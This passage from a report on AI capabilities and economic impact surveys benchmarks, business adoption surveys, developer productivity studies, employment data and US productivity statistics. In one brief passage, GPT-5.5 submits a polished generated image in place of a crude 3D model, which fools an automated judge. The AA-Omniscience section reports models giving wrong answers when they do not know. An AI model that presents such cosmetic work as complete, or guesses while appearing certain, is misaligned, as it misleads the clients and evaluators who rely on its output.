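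METR has also begun to test judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". So models are improving at this work too, but from a much lower level than in coding.

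The gap also appears inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well its coding agents do real research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, models succeed about as often on work that would take a person a working week, more than ten times as long. OpenAI's agents also succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

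The gap is even wider at a higher success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. He calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. Part of that gap comes from comparing different models, and the ratio fell to 33 when he matched them. Some real work tasks may also be impossible to complete as assigned, and if more than a fifth were, no agent could reach 80% success. Naam's ratios therefore probably overstate the difference in ability, but they are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an employer can hand over.

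Jobs also combine many tasks. If a piece of work has ten steps and an agent gets each right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time, assuming errors are independent and nobody catches them. At 99% per step, it gets all ten right 90% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore matter more to an employer than a large gain on harder problems.

An employer can't tell from a test score alone whether to use an AI or a person, because the cost of using AI varies widely. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics for under $3 each on average. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

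### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of saying it does not know. The firm reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. A few weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

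The model with full marks on ARC-AGI-3 thus guesses far more readily than some of its rivals. But the guessing rate doesn't account for how much each model knows. A model that knows 90 answers in 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest makes about six errors. One that knows 50 and guesses on 11% of the rest makes nearly as many. The second is easier to work with because it declines to answer most of the questions it can't answer, so a person can see which ones to fill in. With the first, somebody has to check all 96 answers to find the six wrong ones.

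### Tests on paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At publication, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of cases. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% on the same measure for GPT-5.2.

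The same GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The test contains 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI says the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human judges compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept them.

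A GDPval task often ends in a document or spreadsheet, while a freelance project in the other test may need a working 3D model, matching images and a video timed to a voiceover. A serious flaw in any of these can make the whole package unusable.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%.) Not all of this sixfold rise came from better models, because the testers also improved the setup. For example, they added a second agent that criticizes the first one's work until it accepts the work or the budget runs out.

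Fable 5 had a spending cap of $150 a project, and about one in six of its attempts was acceptable. If every attempt had cost $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950, far more than the median freelancer's price. Most attempts cost less than the cap, and prices may fall, but the client also has to check the results to find the acceptable ones.

Checking AI projects is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. But it accepted far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while people accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this.

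These projects also show that time horizons do not suit every kind of work, because models did not succeed less often on projects that take people longer. Models quickly finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

Even the Remote Labor Index is easier than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed it, GDPval and a third test in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that high scores would not mean that AI could do whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Their employer, Epoch AI, has since tried six models on its staff's work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

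### Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage runs to the end of 2027, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by then. In mid-2026, Marcus counted at most two tasks as met, but he did not name them. The table compares all ten with results up to early December.

| Task | Closest evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, with its jokes and plot twists | None from the tests above | Unclear |
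| Read a new novel and explain characters and motives | None from the tests above | Unclear |
| Write short biographies without invented facts | High guessing rates in some models | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | 70–100% on ARC-AGI-3 | Partly |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | High guessing rates in some models | Unclear |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Much larger programs, but not free of bugs or from a description alone | Partly |
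| Write Pulitzer-caliber books almost unaided | None from the tests above | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays almost unaided | None from the tests above | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries almost unaided | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Yes, if mathematics counts |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into computer-checkable form | Two of the largest proofs in mathematics | Yes |

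The evidence is strongest for the last task. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math published a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which was produced in 24 days (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. As worded, the task covers any proof in the literature, but few are harder than these two.

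Without human input, Claude found an algorithm that overturned a basic assumption of computer science, and AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so a strict judge could count only discoveries in physics, chemistry or medicine, where the evidence is weaker.

Models have partly met two of the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in unfamiliar games, but its worlds are much simpler than those of commercial games, and the Center for AI Safety lists playtesting a real-time game among the work that models could not do in July. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate a program of about 535,000 lines in 11 days. That is over 50 times the length the task requires, but Sumner is an expert and had a working program to copy. For biographies and briefs, a model can look up facts, so how often it guesses when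 answering from memory doesn't settle whether it can write them reliably.

Marcus's limit of two is still defensible if only clear successes count. If he had two other tasks in mind, such as reading novels, the total is now four. His count also predates both October results. Brundage's bet is still difficult, because without the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks he would need all eight of the others. Those two tasks matter for deciding whether AI equals the best people at everything, but an AI could fail both and still change the economy greatly.

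### Whether coordination matters more than solo skill

*How and when does AI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) offers a reason why the economy has changed so little while test scores have risen sharply. Most tests measure one agent working alone, but firms produce by combining the work of many. In a summary of the essay, Alex Imas distinguishes competence (skill at individual tasks) from coordination (agents' ability to work together). He expects the economy to change when AI crosses thresholds in both, and thinks the most visible changes may come from coordination. Imas has bet with Ben Moll against growth of 15% a year, and now directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind.

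The argument draws on economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist. A firm grows until doing one more activity itself costs more than buying the result from someone else. If agents could coordinate at low cost, firms could grow much larger. Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure.

Some evidence suggests that agents can do more together than alone. The critic agent improved results on the Remote Labor Index. Researchers at Harvard built a system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, and the agents gradually specialize. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* presents this system as support for the idea that better rules, as well as stronger models, can make groups more capable. Large teams of agents also produced the computer-checked proofs. But proofs are unusually easy to divide because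 a program can check each piece before anyone uses it, and no such program exists for a marketing campaign or a hospital ward.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found broad, gradual improvement and little sign of sudden jumps, which counts against an abrupt threshold in competence. There might still be one in coordination, since a group of agents could become useful suddenly once each member makes few enough mistakes. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also expect the next jump in machine intelligence to be "plural, social", but this is a prediction, and they too have ties to Google.

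A simpler explanation for AI's limited economic effect so far is that single agents aren't good enough yet. They still fail most freelance projects and fall short of the standard of an employee at Epoch AI, so firms would have reason to hold back even if agents coordinated perfectly. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the model fixed, vary the number of agents and the rules they follow, and measure the cost of each accepted project. If Imas and his co-authors are right, better coordination should at some point cut that cost sharply without any improvement in the model.

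## How far AI is used at work, and what firms get from it

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2026 range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, and most of those that use it do so lightly. Software developers, the main exception, now write far more code with AI, but the number of finished products has risen much less. In other fields, most firms report no effect so far on productivity or employment.

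### Why the adoption figures disagree

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether each one used AI "in any of its business functions" during the previous two weeks. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Before November 2025, the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 under the old wording, and that the new wording lifted it to about 18%. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a jump caused by the new wording, not by more businesses using AI.

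The Census rate is low partly because it counts every firm once, however small. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI. In the October 2026 data charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), 40.7% of them used it.

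Measured AI adoption can depend heavily on whether one counts firms or the workers they employ. If 99 firms had five workers each, one firm had 500, and only the big firm used AI, adoption would be 1% counted by firms but about 50% counted by workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that weighting by employment raised the Census rate for last winter from 18% to 32%.

Other surveys ask different people. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals whether they use generative AI for work. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty asks executives about their firms and weights the answers by employment, so its figure includes workers who don't use AI themselves. Allen treats it as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI. McKinsey's survey covers 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, more than a third of them at organizations with revenue above $1 billion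 (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

Payment records don't depend on survey respondents knowing which AI tools their colleagues use. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the latest adoption rate. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, and its index misses free tools and AI features inside other software, as the St. Louis Fed warns in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

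| Measure | What counts as adoption | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | The firm used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% of US firms, September–October 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | The person uses generative AI for work | 41% of US workers, November 2025 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | The worker's employer uses AI | 78% of US workers, November 2025 |
| McKinsey | The organization regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% of respondents, May–June 2026 |
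| Ramp | The firm paid for an AI product that month | 56.8% of Ramp's business customers, October 2026 |

AI companies also publish their own usage figures. Daily users of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, grew more than fivefold, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026). This suggests strong demand, but it doesn't show what share of workers use Copilot or how much of their work they do with it. The best guides to how many use AI are the Census figure for American firms and the worker survey for individuals.

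### How much of the work

A firm can count as an adopter while hardly using AI. In the worker survey, 41% used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. If AI doubled what they got done in that time, their weekly output would rise by about 4%.

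Hours of use can understate AI's effect, because an agent can keep working after its user has turned to something else. These surveys also predate the strongest models of 2026, but Ramp's newer spending data show the same pattern. In October 2026, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, less than the price of one ordinary chatbot subscription. The top 10% of firms spent $801 per employee, and the top 1% spent $10,200. That top 1%, mostly venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services, accounted for 80% of what Ramp's customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

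Because AI prices are falling, spending understates growth in use. Total AI spending rose only 1.65% in October, but the average price of a million tokens, the units of text for which AI companies bill, fell by 21%. These figures imply that businesses used over a quarter more tokens than in September. AI companies' revenue is still growing fast, though more slowly than before. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks nearly 20,000 AI businesses that take payments through Stripe. Their revenue grew at an annual rate of about 80% in the 13 weeks to 8 November, down from 140% a few months earlier.

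Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tested whether AI agents now work around the clock by comparing token use on weekdays and at weekends. Token use drops sharply at weekends, as corporate card spending does, so people still seem to direct most of the work. The test can't rule out every kind of autonomy, because an agent that answers customers has less to do when fewer customers get in touch. But it does suggest that few firms have agents doing large amounts of work unattended.

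### Faster than the computer, with a catch

AI has spread quickly by historical standards. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work. About a quarter used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, and 37% did in 1989. About a fifth of Americans used the internet in 1997, two years after it opened fully to commercial traffic. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the worker survey, found that nearly 40% of working-age adults used generative AI after a similar period. Electricity spread far more slowly. The first central power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of American factories' mechanical power in 1900 and passed half only around 1920.

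Part of AI's lead comes from those earlier technologies. Anyone with a phone or computer can try a chatbot in a minute, whereas a factory owner had to buy motors and rearrange the building to electrify. Workers who had a computer in 1984 probably used it most days, so it may be fairer to compare the computer's 25% with AI's 12% daily use in late 2025, which puts AI behind.

Firms expect steady growth in adoption, and their forecasts have become more accurate. According to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed, just over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put expected use at 20–23% in the months to May, slightly below the 24.6% that followed in the fall.

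### From code to finished software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests, which are code changes added to the product after colleagues have checked them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

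Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice. The company reached its target in the tenth month. With the strictest controls for changes over time, the gain was 1.5-fold, so other causes may explain part of the doubling. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of it. Individual code changes also became larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

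The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which is good evidence that AI did not add a lot of obviously broken code to the product. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Developers don't undo a change if nobody notices its flaw, so problems from less thorough review could appear later. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gain as an upper bound for the industry. The gain was largest in newer code and barely present in the oldest, which matters because many firms depend on old software.

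Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gain further towards the customer. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. For developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, output multiplied as follows:

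| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

People absorb much of the difference. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the changes, fit them together and judge when a version is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate how well AI's output can replace this human effort, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution. Their estimate is 0.25, which means that it replaces human effort poorly. If code and human effort have equal weight at one stage, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

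output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. These figures use equal weights for illustration, but with any weights the gain has a ceiling until people work faster or AI also takes over the next stage.

More releases also doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps were released in 2025 and 2026, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find good ones, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The data also leave out software that companies build for internal use, so they would miss any gains there.

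The share of code AI writes is an even weaker guide to output. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised programmers' quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. This estimate covers earlier tools and light users, which helps explain why it is so far below the others.

Earlier experiments were less encouraging. In METR's 2025 randomized trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. The original programmers now took 18% less time with AI and a new group took 4% less, though both margins of error included zero. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do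 without AI. The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date, but the gap between the programmers' estimates and the measured times is still a good reason to distrust self-reported gains.

Code review may not always limit how fast software is released. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that only 1% of the developers surveyed had never reviewed code with AI, and that 79% used it to understand changes. Between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own. If AI reviews become reliable enough to replace human ones, the number of releases could grow faster even if AI gets no better at writing code. For now, 89% of developers check whether AI's comments are valid, which takes time.

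### What firms outside software report

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Fitting even one Industrial Revolution into a decade would require growth of nearly 5% a year. Executives are not specialists in forecasting AI, and they answered before the large advances of 2026, but they decide how quickly their firms will reorganize around AI.

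Gains on particular jobs can be much larger. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company resolve about 15% more issues per hour, with novices improving most. Whether such gains raise a firm's profits depends on how much of its work they cover and whether competitors make the same gains.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, wrote in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, published in October 2026, that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". He compared the seven largest technology companies with the other 493 firms in the S&P 500 share index, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. Revenue per worker and profit margins had risen for the seven and stayed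 flat for the rest. In an earlier set of his figures, which Fortune published in July, the seven firms' margins rose from about 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while the others' stayed near 10%.

*The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) found that profit margins in sectors outside technology were flat, cyclical or falling. This is strong evidence against a large, general rise in profits. It is weaker evidence that AI has had no payoff at all, because Slok compares sellers of AI with everyone else, not heavy users with light users. If every supermarket cuts its costs with AI, competition may push them all to lower prices, leaving margins where they were. Some margins were also under pressure well before ChatGPT. In health care, for example, they have halved since 2015, and any gain from AI would have to be detected against that decline.

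Profit margins are also too coarse to reveal small gains. A company with revenue of $300,000 per worker needs $3,000 more profit per worker to raise its margin by one percentage point. If it spends about $196 per worker on AI a year, as Ramp's median customer does, it would need a fifteenfold return on that spending. Large listed companies may spend more, but most could be getting good value from AI without any visible change in their margins.

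Listed firms as a whole look better in a New York Fed analysis. Their real revenue per worker grew by 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.7% in the previous decade, and their operating margins rose from about 16% to 18% (Nordqvist, 2026, *Higher revenue per worker leaves the wage question unanswered*). These figures include the technology giants, and the period starts three years before ChatGPT, so they don't contradict Slok or show that AI caused the improvement.

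Apollo has a financial interest in this debate because it is a large lender and sells credit investments, which look better when shares look risky. On 20 November Slok used *The Daily Spark* to tell investors that bonds looked increasingly attractive "with the AI trade wobbling". But that same month he also wrote that AI creates far more jobs than it displaces and is the main source of American growth. His margin figures also come from public company accounts that anyone can check. Goldman Sachs, which earns fees when companies raise money, expects AI investment to pay off eventually, but Slok is describing results so far.

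Slok's claim that mainstream companies are "pulling back" has less support. Spending at Ramp's median firm rose by 93 cents per employee in October, and in the top 10% it was roughly flat.

### Employment

The Census Bureau has asked firms how AI changed their total employment over six months. In the round that ended in February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to Tabarrok. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about firms in its region. These surveys count firms, not jobs, so a few large employers could still be cutting many jobs. Firms also find it easier to report layoffs than people they would otherwise have hired. PYMNTS's *60% of Small Business AI Users Do More Without Adding Staff* (2026) found that small firms were 9.7 percentage points more likely to skip a full-time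 hire because of AI than to lay someone off.

A drop in hiring would hurt young people first, and the best-known payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025), found that pattern in records from ADP, the largest American payroll processor. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not suffer the same decline.

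That study links jobs to AI by estimating which tasks AI could do, not by recording who used it. It compares workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of a bad year for the whole company but not the effect of a shock that hits only its junior programmers. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and stopped when interest rates rose, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) accepts that AI is having some effect on early-career workers, but describes the overall effects on employment as small and mixed.

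Records of actual AI spending suggest the opposite. Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, matched payment records from Ramp with workforce data from Revelio Labs for more than 21,000 American firms and found that firms that adopted AI grew their employment by 10%, including entry-level jobs. But growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, and Ramp earns money when its customers spend. Even if AI caused the growth, adopters could be taking business from competitors that then shrink. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs looked at whole industries outside manufacturing, which would capture some of those losses, and found that employment grew more slowly where more firms used AI. This is only a correlation, though, and some of the industries that use AI most overhired during the pandemic.

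Customer support jobs should be among the first lost to AI, because chatbots do much the same work. In Ramp's data, support teams' share of classified AI spending rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian thinks chatbots may explain the rise. That spending is too recent to have affected the payroll and Census results above. If chatbots are now replacing support workers, job losses should be largest at the firms whose chatbot spending has grown most since the summer.

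## What national productivity statistics show

American labor productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Much of that increase came before many firms used generative AI, although some economists see the first effects of AI in it. Growth in the first three quarters of 2026 was no faster than the average since 2019.

### The latest figures and how to read them

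The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes labor productivity every quarter for the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about 75% of the economy. It reported 3.6% growth for the third quarter of 2026, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose 3.7% and hours rose 0.1%. These are annualized rates, so productivity rose about 0.9% from the second quarter to the third, and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

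The yearly figure is the better guide, because quarterly rates fluctuate and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revises them heavily. The BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put annualized productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. Less than three weeks later, the estimate was cut to 1.8%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). The previous quarter's figure was revised up from 4.9% to 5.2%, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*.

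| Quarter | Annualized, earlier estimate | Annualized, revised | Over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8% | – | 2.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% | about 2.5% (calculated) |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | – | 2.1% |

Year-over-year productivity growth slowed between the first and third quarters of 2026 because two very strong quarters in mid-2025 dropped out of the comparison. In November, a headline could accurately have reported either a 3.6% surge or slowing growth.

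The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates total factor productivity (TFP) once a year. Its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that TFP grew 0.8% in 2025, about half the 1.5% of 2024. It attributes 0.9 percentage points of 2025's 2.2% growth in labor productivity to more capital per hour worked, 0.4 to a more experienced and educated workforce, and 0.8 to TFP. These figures don't add up to 2.2 because of rounding.

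| Period | Labor productivity, % a year | TFP, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Productivity growth is now much faster than in the weak years after 2007, but it has only returned to its 1990s pace. TFP still grows more slowly than it did in 2000–2007.

The gains are also narrow. TFP rose in 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) release summarized by Targeted News Service. In 2024 it rose in 13 of 21, according to the BLS *Productivity News Releases* page. The counts are only roughly comparable because the two releases divide the economy slightly differently. Wholesalers are not among the heaviest users of AI, and if AI were already raising productivity across the whole economy, TFP should have risen in more than seven industries.

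Europe has access to most of the same AI systems, but its productivity has grown far more slowly. European Central Bank economists calculated in 2024 that output per hour rose about 1% in the euro area between late 2019 and mid-2024, and almost 7% in the United States. Both figures cover the whole economy, so the American one is lower than the BLS rates imply. Europe had other troubles, including a jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the comparison ends before the strongest models appeared. Still, the gap suggests that factors specific to the United States explain much of its productivity pickup through mid-2024.

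### Whether AI caused the pickup

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford made the best-known case that AI is raising productivity in a February 2026 Financial Times article titled "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible". *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) summarizes his argument. The government had just cut its estimate of job gains in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing at a healthy rate, which implied more output per hour worked. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He concluded that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase".

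Later data weakened the case for a productivity take-off in 2025. BLS now estimates that productivity grew 2.1% that year on annual averages, or 2.5% from fourth quarter to fourth quarter. The annual-average figure for 2024 was 3.0%, so by that measure growth slowed in the year of the supposed take-off. The job revision removed about 400,000 jobs from a total of nearly 160 million, which raises measured productivity by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

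Brynjolfsson warned that several more periods of sustained growth were needed to confirm the trend. In the three quarters since then, annualized growth has averaged 2.2%, the same as the average since 2019. The data are too noisy for three quarters to rule out the trend, but so far they don't confirm it.

The jobs data may also contain an error that overstates productivity. Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, explains that employers often include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they give BLS but omit them from unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. BLS later adjusts its job totals to match those reports. If the reports omit many of these workers, the adjustment makes measured hours too low and output per hour too high. Fleming thinks the effect may have grown over 2024 and 2025, though nobody has measured it well.

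He nevertheless sees a revival, and estimates trend growth at 2.5% a year in early 2026, the strongest since 1997–2005. He calculates the trend with a Hodrick–Prescott filter, which separates long-run movements from short cycles. The filter is least reliable at the end of a series, where the newest figures have a large influence and there are no later ones to correct them. Year-over-year growth has since slowed to 2.1%, which will probably lower his estimate.

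Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve disagree with Brynjolfsson about the cause of the recent pickup in productivity. They find that AI's effects on national productivity appear small so far, and that the pickup probably reflects factors older than the spread of generative AI. Economists have suggested several, including remote work, the wave of new businesses that started in 2020, and firms' efforts to save labor when workers were scarce. Carollo and colleagues still think it likely that AI will have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the transition lies ahead. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, too early to account for the models released that autumn.

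The timing suggests that AI did not cause much of the recent acceleration in U.S. productivity, at least at first. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and calculates growth of 2.7% a year from then until late 2025. ChatGPT had been released only weeks before the acceleration began, and in September 2023 the Census Bureau found that fewer than 4% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services. Even if those firms had produced a tenth of all output, they would have needed to raise their productivity by about 12% in a single year to lift national growth from 1.5% to 2.7%. Measuring from early 2023 also makes growth look faster, because productivity had fallen in 2022.

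Industry data offer slightly more support for an AI effect. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, found that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the change in the national figure. The study also ranks industries from the worst contributor to the best and adds up their contributions. The running total stays below zero until the industries counted make up about 64% of the economy's value added, so a small group of industries accounts for the whole net gain. Gains are more concentrated than before the pandemic.

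Technology is probably part of that group. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told clients that output in information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He took this as a sign that AI was making a large contribution. This fits evidence that software developers use AI most. But Brown acknowledged that these firms had overhired during the pandemic, and cutting surplus staff raises output per worker with or without AI.

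If AI had caused the entire increase in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, it would be adding 0.7 percentage points. That is more than steam added in its best decades and matches what American firms gained from computing and telecommunications in 1974–1990. AI's contribution is almost certainly smaller, because the 2.2% is an average since 2019 and includes three years before ChatGPT. AI could therefore be having a measurable effect, as optimists claim, but one far smaller than an Industrial Revolution in a decade.

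### Spending on data centers

Spending on building AI also raises GDP, whether or not anyone becomes more productive by using it. A Federal Reserve note (2026) says the main distinction to monitor is whether AI's effects remain concentrated in investment or start to transform employment and national productivity. It found limited signs of broad transformation in the data, although financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI.

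Suppose a company spends $50 billion on a data center, with $30 billion going to imported chips and $20 billion to American builders and equipment makers. Statisticians add $50 billion of investment to GDP and subtract $30 billion of imports, so GDP rises by $20 billion. That is real output, but the construction crews may be no more productive than before. The extra GDP also disappears if the company doesn't build another data center the next year.

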